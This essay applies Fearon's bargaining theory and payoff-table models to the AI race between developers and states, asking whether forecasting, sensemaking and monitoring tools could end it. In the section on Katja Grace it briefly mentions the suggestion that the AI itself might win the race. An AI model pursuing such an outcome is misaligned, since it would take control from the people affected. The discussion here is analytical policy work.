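# Which causes of coordination failure over AI better information could fix

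## Why parties who would all gain from a deal may fail to reach one

A coordination failure is an outcome that every party likes less than another they could have reached together. For example, two shops may undercut each other until neither makes a profit, or two countries may arm against each other at great expense and end up no safer. In artificial intelligence (AI), the worry is racing. Companies and governments develop the technology at full speed, although many of the people in charge say they would prefer pacing, which means developing it only as fast as safety work can keep up.

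AI companies have been unusually open about this problem. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, a questioner asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," said Hassabis. Dario Amodei, the head of rival Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin*. Six months after Davos, 1,171 employees of frontier companies (those that build the most capable models) signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. By mid-September the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI were also calling for a slower pace. The leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked, as ABC News' *AI rivals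 found rare agreement on safety* (2026) pointed out, but competition, the pursuit of profit and resistance from the White House stood in the way of doing it together.

Such a failure can leave safety work unfinished. A company with two months of tests left might cut them to two weeks when it learns that a competitor is about to release a model. Miles Brundage, a contributor to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), warns that rapid development is already driving companies to cut corners. Anthropic did show some restraint at the end of November, when it put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January. But according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, both Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that slowing down makes them lose ground to competitors.

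The pattern is similar between states, but the fear is greater. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers need to slow down and also that authoritarian states must not build AI first. An official in Beijing could easily believe that developers need to slow down but that the United States must not build AI first. If both governments would accept a slower race but neither will slow down alone, the race stays fast even though neither wants that.

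Several proposals for ending the race rely on information tools, which change what the parties know. A forecasting system estimates how likely future events are. *Design sketches* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, imagines one that anybody could query like a search engine and that would match the best human forecasters. A sensemaking aid assembles scattered evidence into an account of what is going on. One example is Forethought's idea of automated analysis of public sources, which would make self-serving conduct transparent. A monitoring system checks what a party is doing. Forethought's *AI for civilizational sanity* discusses a version that would verify compliance with an agreement without revealing confidential information. Monitoring can also be done without AI. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with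 the same access as an employee. Other tools, such as the automated negotiation in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), would help the parties strike a deal rather than change what they know.

Whether any of these would end a given race depends on why the race goes on, and there is more than one possible reason.

### The puzzle of costly conflict

Most attempts to classify the reasons deals fail borrow from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) began from the observation that war is costly, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division of territory or power the war would end with. Although neither side knows who would win, they can settle according to their chances. Saying that a government went to war because it expected to gain therefore explains very little. An explanation has to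 show what kept the two sides from finding a settlement that each preferred to fighting.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of taking all of it, and each side loses 10 by fighting. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. A will accept any settlement that gives it more than 50. B will accept any that gives it more than 30, and so gives A less than 70. Both therefore do better with any split that gives A between 50 and 70 than by fighting, and these splits make up the bargaining range.

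If the whole prize counts as 1, A wins with probability $p$, and the costs of fighting are $c_A$ and $c_B$, then A's share in an acceptable split runs from $p - c_A$ to $p + c_B$. The width of this range is the sum of the two costs, so higher costs widen it. A change in the balance of strength shifts the range but doesn't close it. If A's chance of winning rises to 90%, for example, the acceptable splits give A between 80% and 100% of the prize. The danger of an AI race may therefore not be enough to stop it. On Fearon's reasoning, a more destructive conflict leaves more deals that both sides would prefer to fighting, yet they may still fail to reach one.

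The result requires that there is one true probability that A wins, even if the parties' estimates of it differ, that neither side likes gambling on all or nothing, and that the prize is finely divisible. Fearon also treats each state as a single rational actor, which excludes leaders who misjudge out of bias and leaders who collect the gains of war while their citizens bear the losses. The last exclusion matters for AI because, if a company's owners take the profits of racing and the public bears most of the risk, the companies may have no better deal to find among themselves. The race would then be bad for the world without being a coordination failure between the racers, and helping them understand each other would not fix it.

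### What can keep the parties out of the range

Fearon found three logically sound explanations. One is that a party has private information about its own strength or intentions, which the others lack, and a reason to misrepresent it. In the earlier example of a prize of 100, if A puts its own chance of winning at 90% and B puts its own at 60%, A holds out for 80 and B for 50. No split of 100 can satisfy both, although the true bargaining range is as wide as before.

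Fearon insists that ignorance alone does not explain the failure, since each side knows that the other has secrets, and both would gain if they pooled what they know and found the range of deals both would accept. They don't do so because they are also bargaining over shares. A weak party gets better terms by pretending to be strong, and a strong one may prefer to hide its plans because disclosure would spoil them. Since both understand this, neither believes what the other says. The Davos answers have the same weakness. An executive who meant to race on regardless could have given them too, so a rival cannot learn much from them, even if they were sincere. A tool that only helps parties make statements therefore helps far less than one that lets others check them.

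In a commitment problem, by contrast, a deal that all parties prefer fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it and nothing stops it from doing so. Suppose A and B agree about the odds of winning a fight and would both be content with a split of 60 to 40, but A is growing, and by next year its chance of winning will be 90%. A could then reopen the bargain. B's expected value from fighting would be 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0, so B would have to accept almost nothing. If most of the prize's value lies in the years after that, B does better to fight now, while fighting is still worth 30. Neither side has hidden anything, and A would willingly promise not to press its advantage, but the deal still fails because B can't rely on that promise.

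*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's list to states racing for superintelligence, treats commitment as the more serious of the two problems. The first state to get there might gain so large a lead that no other country could hold it to its promises. Whether it would depends partly on nuclear weapons. According to the essay, superintelligence could take away a rival's ability to strike back. Fearon, writing in the Perry World House collection, argues that artificial general intelligence will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. If he is right, the state that falls behind will keep considerable leverage.

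The remaining explanation is that the stakes are indivisible, meaning the parties cannot split the prize in a way that satisfies them. If A must get either 100 or 0, neither outcome falls within the range of 50 to 70 that both sides would prefer to a fight. Fearon's example is the question of which prince should sit on the throne of Spain. He doubted that indivisibility explains many wars, because disputes usually involve several issues, and the side that gives way on one can be compensated on another or with money. The parties can also draw lots. A lottery that gives A a 60% chance of the whole prize is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is 10 more for each than a fight at the same odds. Fearon notes that Mafia families have apparently allocated construction contracts this way. He thought domestic politics would often explain why parties don't use a side payment or lottery. Powell (2006) went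 further and argued that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem.

### From a war to a race

A theory of war has to be adapted before it applies to a technology race. In Fearon's basic model, war is a single decision that imposes losses on both sides from the start. A race is a long series of small advances, most of which benefit the party that makes them.

Fudenberg and Koh build their model around this difference. Two firms each advance their technology at a steady speed until they choose to stop, and stopping is final. At every moment, a firm earns a profit that rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Development also carries a hazard, a chance of disaster per unit of time that depends only on how far the leader has got. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it. Once both firms stop, they keep earning from what they have built,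 and the danger grows no further.

Whether a firm wants to keep developing AI then depends on how its rate of profit growth compares with the yearly chance of disaster. Suppose its rival stands still, and another year of development would raise the firm's profits by 30% with a 5% chance of disaster. Carrying on is worth the risk, and in the model such a firm wants to carry on whatever its rival does. Fudenberg and Koh call this problem competition. If the year would instead raise profits by 5% with a 30% chance of disaster, the firm would like to stop, provided that its rival stops too. They call this problem coordination.

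The low-risk case adds a cause to Fearon's list, which is that incentives can conflict even under full knowledge. Both firms know exactly how dangerous the next step is, and both take it. Part of what each hopes to gain would be taken from its rival, so when both advance, those gains cancel out but the danger remains. With many competitors, this becomes a multipolar trap, in which any competitor that holds back is overtaken by the rest.

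This cause overlaps with the commitment problem, and a contract that a court could enforce would solve either. Fearon's discussion of commitment includes an extreme case in which striking first is so advantageous that no peaceful bargain can hold. Distinguishing the two is still useful because the temptation to break an agreement arises at different times. In the example of the growing rival, A does not want to break the bargain until it has become stronger, so an agreement has to guard against that later moment. When incentives conflict from the outset, restraint costs a firm money from the first day, so an agreement has to change how much the firm would earn by racing.

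The other addition is shared ignorance of the danger. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms know the hazard at each level of technology, but real developers do not. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by employees who are among the people best placed to know, says it is hard to predict how much automating AI research will speed up progress. In Fearon's account of war, one side always has the information the other lacks. For example, A knows its own strength even if B does not. If no one knows how dangerous the next model will be, no one has that information to disclose. All the parties could underestimate the hazard, race without any disagreement or bad faith, and learn too late that they would all have preferred to slow down. Inspecting rivals would not help with this, but research into the danger or good forecasts might.

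### Finding the cause that matters

A real race may well have all five of these causes at once. Saying which one a tool would have to remove requires three more terms.

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Racing can be an equilibrium even if everybody dislikes it, because a party that slows down alone only falls behind. When each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does, racing together and stopping together may both be equilibria, and which one the firms reach depends on what they expect each other to do.

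Common knowledge can change those expectations. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose the heads of two laboratories would each slow down if the other did, and each has privately learned this about the other. The first may still doubt that the second knows she is willing. She then expects him to keep racing as a precaution, so she keeps racing too. A public declaration can remove the doubt that private reports leave, because each sees the other reading it. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing the employees' statement, saying that it helps to establish common knowledge that the industry may need ways to coordinate.

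The binding cause is the one whose removal would change the outcome while the other conditions stay as they are. Causes that are present but not binding are easy to mistake for it. Rivals nearly always keep secrets, and no world government enforces states' promises, yet most disputes between states do not end in war. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are therefore necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether a particular dispute turns violent is partly a matter of chance. Fearon had already granted that constant features of international politics cannot explain why one bargain fails and another succeeds. He thought the answer lay in details such as how fast power is shifting and how much each side would lose by fighting.

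A tool is easy to misjudge when a race has two causes, each sufficient to keep it going. Suppose A is hiding its present strength and is also certain to grow stronger. An inspection system reveals A's strength, and the parties now agree on the odds, but B fights anyway because A will be stronger next year. By the definition above, neither cause is binding on its own. The inspection system worked but did not prevent the fight, though it might be indispensable once something else had dealt with A's growth.

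The first step is therefore to apply the full-information test, which is whether the race would continue if all the relevant facts were common knowledge. If so, an information tool cannot end the race alone. Otherwise, the next step is to find out which facts are missing, starting with how dangerous the technology is, which the parties may not know or agree on, and then what each rival can do and intends, which it may be hiding. Timing comes next, because even willing parties have to notice a change in a rival's pace soon enough to respond. Non-binding promises and indivisible stakes come last, because information can at most support some other remedy for them.

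## Would the race continue if everyone knew everything?

The full-information test assumes that certain facts become common knowledge, including how dangerous the next model is, how far each developer has got, what each stands to gain, and how fast each is moving at any moment. Everything else stays the same, so the developers still want what they wanted before, and no new authority enforces their promises.

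The test comes first because a clear yes rules out the most tools at once. Even the best conceivable forecasting or monitoring system could at most give everyone the full information that the test assumes. The test also needs less evidence than one might expect, because it requires knowing only how each developer would act if nothing were hidden, not what each is hiding. Most of that can be learned by asking whether a developer would slow down if it could see that its rivals had, and whether it would race if it could see that they were racing.

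The parties can know everything in advance except what each of them will choose, which the test is meant to determine. So there are three possible answers: the race must continue, it must stop, or it could go either way depending on what the parties expect of each other.

### How the danger changes the game

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose once between slowing down and racing. If both slow down, each gets 10. If only one races, it gets 14 and the other gets 4. If both race, neither gets ahead and each gets 8. If either or both race, there is also a probability $p$ of a disaster that reduces everyone's payoff to zero. The table lists A's payoff and then B's, first without the risk of disaster and then as expected payoffs for two values of $p$.

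| | No danger | $p$ = 10% | $p$ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| A races, B slows down | 14, 4 | 12.6, 3.6 | 7, 2 |
| A slows down, B races | 4, 14 | 3.6, 12.6 | 2, 7 |
| Both race | 8, 8 | 7.2, 7.2 | 4, 4 |

At 10%, if B slows down, A gets 10 by slowing down and 12.6 by racing. If B races, A gets 3.6 by slowing down and 7.2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and each gets 7.2, when each could have had 10 if both had slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it does not depend on ignorance, because A would race even if it knew for certain that B would slow down.

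At 50%, A still prefers to race if B races, since 4 is better than 2. But if B slows down, A now gets 10 by slowing down too and only 7 by racing. Racing together and slowing down together are both equilibria. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can each catch a hare alone but must work together to catch a stag.

The change comes at $p = 2/7$, or about 29%, because A gains by racing against a restrained rival only while $14(1-p) > 10$.

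Above that line, the outcome depends on expectations. If A thinks that B will slow down with probability $q$, slowing down is worth $10q + 4(1-p)(1-q)$ to A, and racing is worth $(1-p)(14q + 8(1-q))$. Slowing down is better when $q$ is greater than $0.4(1-p)/p$. With a 30% chance of disaster, A has to be 93% sure that B will slow down. With a 50% chance, A has to be only 40% sure, and with an 80% chance, 10%. A joint public declaration could therefore end the race when the chance of disaster is 50%, but just above the line it would have to be almost completely believable, and at 10% it would achieve nothing. A declaration still doesn't prove that a developer will slow down, because at 50% a developer that means to race gets 7 if it persuades its rival to slow down and only 4 if it doesn't.

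In this table, racing together remains an equilibrium for any $p$ below 1, because once B is racing, A faces the same risk of disaster whether or not it races too. This may not be true of AI. If each racer adds an independent chance $p$ of disaster, two racers survive with probability $(1-p)^2$. When B races, A then gets $4(1-p)$ by slowing down and $8(1-p)^2$ by racing. If $p$ is above 50%, A does better by slowing down whatever B does, so knowing the facts is enough to end the race. Anyone applying the test therefore needs to know how much danger one more racer would add, as well as how dangerous the race already is.

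### When developers can watch each other and respond

The table gives each developer a single choice, but real developers can watch each other and change speed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study such a race in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can start again, and safety improves while the firms wait.

At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed for advancing its capabilities, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, rises at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1. Both firms face a hazard of disaster only while the leading firm is above the threshold, and the hazard stays the same or rises as the leader moves further above it. As in *Racing to Ruin*, a disaster ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate $\alpha$,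 and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate $\beta$. Firms discount future profits at rate $r$. Each firm always knows how capable the other is and how dangerous the situation is, so the model is close to a mathematical version of a full-information test.

Whether the firms would rather pace together or race together is a matter of comparing two growth rates. When both race, profits grow at rate $\alpha-\beta$. When both keep to the threshold, profits grow at $g$ times that rate, but without danger. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant $\lambda$, it acts like extra discounting, and the two courses are worth, per unit of current profit:

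$$P = \frac{1}{r - g(\alpha-\beta)} \qquad\qquad R = \frac{1}{r - (\alpha-\beta) + \lambda}$$

Pacing together, $P$, is worth more than racing together, $R$, when $\lambda$ is greater than $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. This is the lower of the model's two cutoffs. The upper one applies to a leader at the threshold whose rival will race whatever happens. For each moment the leader stays at the threshold, it gives up $(1-g)\alpha$ of profit growth but avoids the hazard. Slowing down, at least for a while, is therefore better than racing when $\lambda$ is greater than $(1-g)\alpha$. If the hazard varies with the gap, Fudenberg and Koh use an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same.

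With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 1/2$, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. If one unit of time is a decade, a firm's own racing increases its profits by roughly 20% a year, its rival's racing reduces them by 10% a year, and the cutoffs are hazards of about 5% and 10% a year.

Below the lower cutoff, firms that start level at the threshold cannot keep pacing forever, because each can guarantee itself at least $R$ by racing, whatever its rival does, and $R$ is more than the value of pacing. At a hazard of 0.3 and a discount rate of 3, for example, pacing is worth 0.4 to each firm and racing together is worth 0.435. Both firms prefer the race, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma, and there is no coordination failure between them. If firms also discount the future heavily enough, perpetual racing is the only equilibrium outcome, even when firms can use threats and rewards. The example doesn't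 meet that condition, so it rules out permanent pacing but not every kind of restraint.

Between the cutoffs, pacing and racing are both equilibria, although both firms prefer pacing. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader at the threshold and a rival slightly behind. If the leader drops to the speed of safety, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time, or two years if a unit is a decade. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to race again too. Slowing down first would then be worth 0.3396 to the leader per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start, so a leader that expects its rival to keep racing will race.

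The result changes if the rival starts pacing when it draws level. The same slowdown is then worth about 0.370, 7% more than racing. If the leader slows down and the rival doesn't pace, the leader does only 1.5% worse than by racing. On these figures, a leader should slow down if it sees more than about a 17% chance that its rival will pace once level. Other figures would give another threshold, but in this example a leader could test its rival's intentions without losing much.

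Above the upper cutoff, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing at every opportunity no longer is, because the leader gains by keeping to the threshold for a while even if its rival never slows down.

All this describes firms that start near the threshold. If both are already far beyond it, a pause means a long wait without growth, and the hazard continues throughout because the systems they have built remain dangerous. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the same discount rate, two firms level with each other will wait for safety only if it can catch up within about 0.12 units of time, or 15 months if a unit is a decade. Firms that would have paced if they had begun in time can therefore pass a point after which they race even with full knowledge of the danger, so the result of the full-information test can change from one year to the next.

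### What the threat of racing can do

Fudenberg and Koh also work out when firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race again. In the simplest arrangement, both firms pace until either stops, and then both race forever. This works only if each firm values pacing at least as much as racing at every level of capability they will reach. Otherwise, a firm would at some point prefer the punishment to pacing.

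The threat must also be credible. Fudenberg and Koh prove their result for cases in which the hazard never rises above $(1-g)\alpha$, so a firm whose rival races wants to race too. If the hazard were higher, the injured firm might prefer to slow down rather than carry out the threat, but above the upper cutoff pacing can continue without the threat.

The threat matters because a firm can gain by cheating. At a constant hazard of 0.9, each firm gets 0.4 if both pace, but a firm that races while its rival keeps pacing regardless gets 0.417. If neither firm could respond to the other, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma and both would race. Pacing can last when each firm can see and respond to a change in the other's speed. Monitoring can therefore help even in a race that looks like a prisoner's dilemma, provided that the parties move repeatedly and respond promptly. Progress that stays hidden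 until a model's release weakens the threat.

Faster safety work can end the race even when better information cannot. If the safety threshold moves at 0.9 of racing speed rather than half, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.1 and 0.2. At a hazard of 0.3, both firms would have raced when safety work was slow, but now each does better by pacing itself, even if its rival keeps racing. The firms' information is the same, but they now give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. If the hazard instead starts at zero and rises gradually with the gap, the firms can get stuck in a race even when safety moves almost as fast as they do.

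### Races with many competitors

Fudenberg and Koh model a race between two firms, but several companies are building frontier AI. Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*, which made the idea of the multipolar trap well known, gives the example of an island of rats. While food is plentiful, the rats have time for art. Once the island is full, any group that gives up art to look for food leaves more descendants, and after some generations no rat makes art. The rats are no better fed, because all their competitors have done the same. Companies in an AI race might likewise give up the last two months of safety tests.

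In another of Alexander's examples, everyone in an imaginary country must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anybody who disobeys or fails to enforce the rule. All the citizens hate the rule, but it lasts because each expects the others to enforce it. A sufficiently public announcement might convince them that nobody would, and then they could all stop the same day. But even if the rats knew everything about their island, the group that gave up art would still outbreed the rest. An information tool could free the citizens but not the rats, so it helps to ask which of them a race resembles before calling it a multipolar trap.

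A reply on the blog Nintil argues that Alexander's essay is too pessimistic, and that niceness can win if people are 95% selfish rather than wholly so. We can check this for two developers using the payoff table. If each values its rival's payoff at 5% of its own, the chance of disaster at which the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt falls only from 29% to 26%. If the chance of disaster is 10%, each would have to value its rival's payoff at about 41% of its own to slow down when its rival does. A little concern for everyone a disaster would hurt could change much more than a little goodwill between competitors, because so many people would be hurt.

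The more parties there are, the less likely they are to all hold back, even if each is fairly reliable. Suppose each party holds back with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all of them hold back is $0.9^5$, or 59%, for five parties and 35% for ten. For ten parties to have a 90% chance of all holding back, each would have to be about 99% reliable.

Adding rivals can make cooperation fail in a stag hunt. In the table's case with a 50% chance of disaster, a developer should slow down if it is at least 40% sure that its rival will too. Suppose the same payoffs apply with several rivals, where "the rival races" means that at least one of them does. If four rivals are each independently 90% likely to slow down, the developer can be 66% sure that all of them will, so it slows down. With nine such rivals, it can be only 39% sure, so it races. Every other developer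 can make the same calculation, so none of them remains 90% likely to slow down.

The calculation is too pessimistic for two reasons. First, parties seldom decide independently. If the same report or inspector persuades all ten, they tend to hold back or race together, and the chance that all ten hold back could be close to 90%. A shared, trusted source can therefore help even if it tells each party little that it did not already know. Second, some defectors matter more than others. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends only on the leading firm's capability, and under their pacing strategy a firm that has fallen behind races to catch up while the leader waits. On that view, the calculation should include only the few parties near the frontier, although a laggard can join them later.

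Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, is more pessimistic about the race. He argues that AI development meets five conditions that together make a coordination failure very hard to escape: many independent actors, choices that harm others, an incentive to defect whatever the others do, a shared preference for mutual restraint, and serious obstacles to enforcement. He draws on the economist Thomas Schelling to argue that as the number of actors grows, each actor benefits less from its own restraint, while the temptation to defect stays the same. He also cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes's point that such dilemmas persist even when everyone fully understands the harm.

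If Dasdan is right that racing is each side's best choice whatever the others do, the race would continue even with full information. But that condition is disputed, and in the payoff table it holds at a 10% chance of disaster and fails at 50%. His main evidence that competition overrides good intentions is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on governing such weapons. The war shows how fast enemies can escalate when a weapon harms the other side, but it is weaker evidence about a technology that might also destroy whoever builds it.

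### Harm that falls on outsiders

In the payoff table, each developer loses everything it would have earned if there is a disaster, but nothing more. Suppose the rest of the world also loses 1,000. At a 10% chance of disaster, racing then imposes an expected loss of 100 on outsiders, far more than the developers could earn together. But A's comparison of 12.6 with 10 doesn't include that loss, so A still races, whether or not it knows about the harm.

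The effect is worse when the developers are not in conflict with each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, at the hazard of 0.3, both firms prefer racing together, even if they trust each other completely. If a unit of time is a decade, that hazard means about a 26% chance of a disaster within ten years. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms took any of society's losses into account.

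Better coordination between firms might even add to the danger. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms that are patient enough relative to their gains from development can sometimes do better by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. An agreement between developers therefore does not guarantee safety, and the public needs to know what they have agreed to do.

Making the developers bear more of the harm would change their choice. At a 10% chance of disaster, a charge of more than 2.6 on racing would turn the game into a stag hunt, and a charge of more than 3.6 would make slowing down the better choice whatever the rival did. In principle, a court could match the smaller charge by fining a racer 26 after a disaster, since a 10% chance of losing 26 is an expected loss of 2.6. But even a lone racer's business is worth only 14 before a disaster and nothing after it, so the court would have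 no money to collect. The charge therefore has to be collected beforehand, perhaps as a tax or a compulsory insurance premium. Governments that race against each other have the same problem on a larger scale. A government has to care about far more of the victims than a company does, but most victims of a global disaster would live in other countries.

Information can still help in such a race if it reaches the people who bear the risk. If voters learned that two companies were willing to accept a 26% chance of disaster, they might demand a tax or a ban. The information would then have helped end the race, but only because a law changed what the companies stood to gain.

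### Whether the race is worth winning

So far, the racer has always had something to gain from racing. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that this may not be true of AI, and that people call it an arms race without checking the payoffs. In her arms race, building weapons costs 1, and whoever has more of them takes 10 from the other side. Each side does better by building, whatever the other does. But if building by either side would destroy everything, both sides would lose 10 and the builder would also lose the 1 it spent. Neither side should then build, even if the other is building.

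Grace's intermediate case has a 50% chance of doom if anyone builds. Building alone then brings an average loss of 1, so a side should hold back if its rival does. If the rival builds, a side loses 10 by holding back and 6 by building, so it should build too. This makes the game a stag hunt. Her figures imply that a side should build whatever its rival does if the chance of doom is below 45%, and should never build if the chance is above 90%. Grace stresses that she made the figures up. Her point is that knowing there is a race isn't enough to tell which game the developers are playing.

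If doom is likely enough, good information might be enough to stop the race. Grace compares this with eating sand. Hardly anyone does it, even without a treaty or inspections, because people know it would do them no good. If AI is that dangerous, a forecasting tool that convinced every developer of the danger could be enough to stop them all from racing, except those who are irrational or have unusual aims.

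The fact that developers are racing does not prove Grace wrong. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) separates what people are doing from what is in their interests. Developers may be racing because they have misjudged what winning would bring. In a 2023 Time article, Grace suggested that the AI itself might win the race. She compared the developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully, but one of them reasons that he can sprint more carefully than Bob, who might be about to sprint anyway.

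Grace reports that her friends object to this. They argue that racing may be worthwhile even at terrible odds if there is some hope of surviving, the other side will build the technology anyway, and the future would be somewhat better under one's own side. She replies that a party can work on safety instead, because safety work also helps the rival avoid disaster.

Grace tested this reply with a simple model in which a rival puts all its effort into capabilities. Unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. A party that puts everything into safety gives up its 50% chance of finishing first, and half of its safety work carries over to the rival. This is still its best choice, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than the chance of winning. The result depends on the rival using the safety work, and her friends doubted that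 it would. Grace says the model probably isn't very good, but it does show that a racing rival is not always a sufficient reason to race.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) try to reach a similar conclusion by revising a prisoner's dilemma in which states choose whether to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field. At first, each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. They then lower the value of racing together from 2 to 1, because haste adds to the risk of catastrophe and undermines safety research. This makes the outcome worse but doesn't change either state's choice, since racing still gets a state 1 instead of 0 if the other races, and 4 instead of 3 if it doesn't.

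They also lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the first state to build AGI might need a very large lead to dominate the others, who could steal its models or sabotage its data centres. Racing alone is now worth no more than mutual restraint, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But on their revised figures, racing is never worse than restraint and is better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race. Whether restraint makes sense therefore depends largely on their further claim that holding back makes a rival less likely to race. They take no position on how to respond to a rival that is certain to race regardless, a case they consider unrealistic.

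Grace's argument works only if racing adds enough risk to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. That threshold is 29 percentage points in the payoff table and 45 in Grace's own figures. Her 2022 essay reported that the median machine-learning researcher surveyed put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10%. If racing added 10 percentage points to the risk, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma under both sets of figures, and AI would not be like sand.

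The tables may, however, undervalue survival. In the payoff table, a developer's worst outcome is to end up with nothing. That fits a company, which can't lose more than it has, but the people who run it would die along with everyone else. At a 10% chance of disaster, the table becomes a stag hunt if the person deciding counts the disaster as a loss of at least 26, on top of the payoffs it wipes out. Somebody who compares a successful career with the death of their family might easily count it as far more. But Grace also mentions that some people hope advanced AI will give them immensely long lives, and for them a delay could mean dying just before it arrives.

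Grace's argument is therefore strongest when a disaster would kill the people making the decisions and they believe it is likely. It is weaker when most of the victims would be outsiders, or when the people in charge think like shareholders and put the danger at a few per cent. Estimates vary enough for this to matter. Nearly half of the researchers in the survey Grace describes in Time gave AI at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Two developers who faced the same payoffs but put the danger at 5% and 50% could believe they were playing different games.

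## When the parties do not know, or do not agree, how dangerous the technology is

One developer may put the danger at 5% and another at 50% even though neither is hiding anything and both have read the same papers and run the same tests. This disagreement differs from shared ignorance, where no developer has an answer because nobody has yet built the system in question.

Neither shared ignorance nor disagreement about the danger is private information in Fearon's sense, so the developers could share all their files and be no better off. Fearon's theory leaves little room for disagreement because he assumed that rational parties with the same evidence would reach the same estimate. Research can reduce shared ignorance, but it settles a disagreement only if both sides accept that the result bears on the question.

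Ignorance can also turn into disagreement without anyone making a mistake. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die that certainly has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. One reasonable figure for a star coming up is 17%, because only one side in six is sure to have one. Another is 67%, because four sides in six might have one. CSET calls the first measure belief and the second plausibility, and thinks they suit AI risk because most of the uncertainty there is ignorance rather than chance. Suppose the star is a disaster. In the last section's payoff table, slowing down starts to make sense at 29%, so two developers who know the same things about the die could act differently. One who went by the lower figure would race, and one who went by the higher would slow down if its rival did.

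*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which reports on a regular survey of AI experts, attributes about half of the variation in their forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and about half to disagreement between them. States may have similar trouble judging who is ahead. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so rivals are likely to reach different conclusions about the balance of power.

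### What a trusted forecast does to a race

Suppose A thinks that racing brings a 10% chance of disaster, B thinks 40%, and each knows what the other thinks. With the payoffs in the table, A does better by racing whatever B does. B would slow down if A did, since B expects 10 if both slow down and only 8.4 from racing alone. But B knows that A will race. B then expects 4.8 from racing and 2.4 from slowing down, so B races as well.

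If a forecaster trusted by both sides now puts the danger at 40%, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Each will slow down if it is at least 60% sure that the other will. The forecast has to be public, because if A changes its mind privately, B will still expect A to race.

If the trusted forecast is 20%, A goes on racing and B loses its reason to want a slowdown. Nothing changes at first, since B was racing anyway, but anyone trying to arrange a slowdown now has to persuade two developers instead of one. The same happens if A and B agree on the midpoint, 25%, because at that estimate both still choose to race.

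A forecast of low risk does more harm where restraint is already working. Suppose both developers put the risk at 40% and were holding back, each getting a payoff of 10. A correct forecast of 20% could lead both to race, and each would get 6.4.

Research into a danger that nobody understands can also help or hurt. In the table below, both developers think two levels of danger are equally likely, and a public study would reveal which is right. The figures assume that the developers slow down together whenever that is an equilibrium.

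| Possible chance of disaster if they race | Without the study | With the study |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or 45% | Both race. Each gets 6, and the overall chance of disaster is 25% | They race only if it is 5%. Each gets 8.8 on average, and the overall chance of disaster is 2.5% |
| 15% or 55% | Both slow down. Each gets 10, and there is no disaster | They slow down only if it is 55%. Each gets 8.4 on average, and the overall chance of disaster is 7.5% |

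Ignorance keeps the race going in the first case but prevents one in the second, so before paying for better forecasts, it is worth finding out whether fear of unknown dangers is already holding somebody back. Exaggerating the danger to restrain developers would be a poor alternative, because once they found out, they would have less reason to believe the next warning.

### Experiments with a hidden threshold

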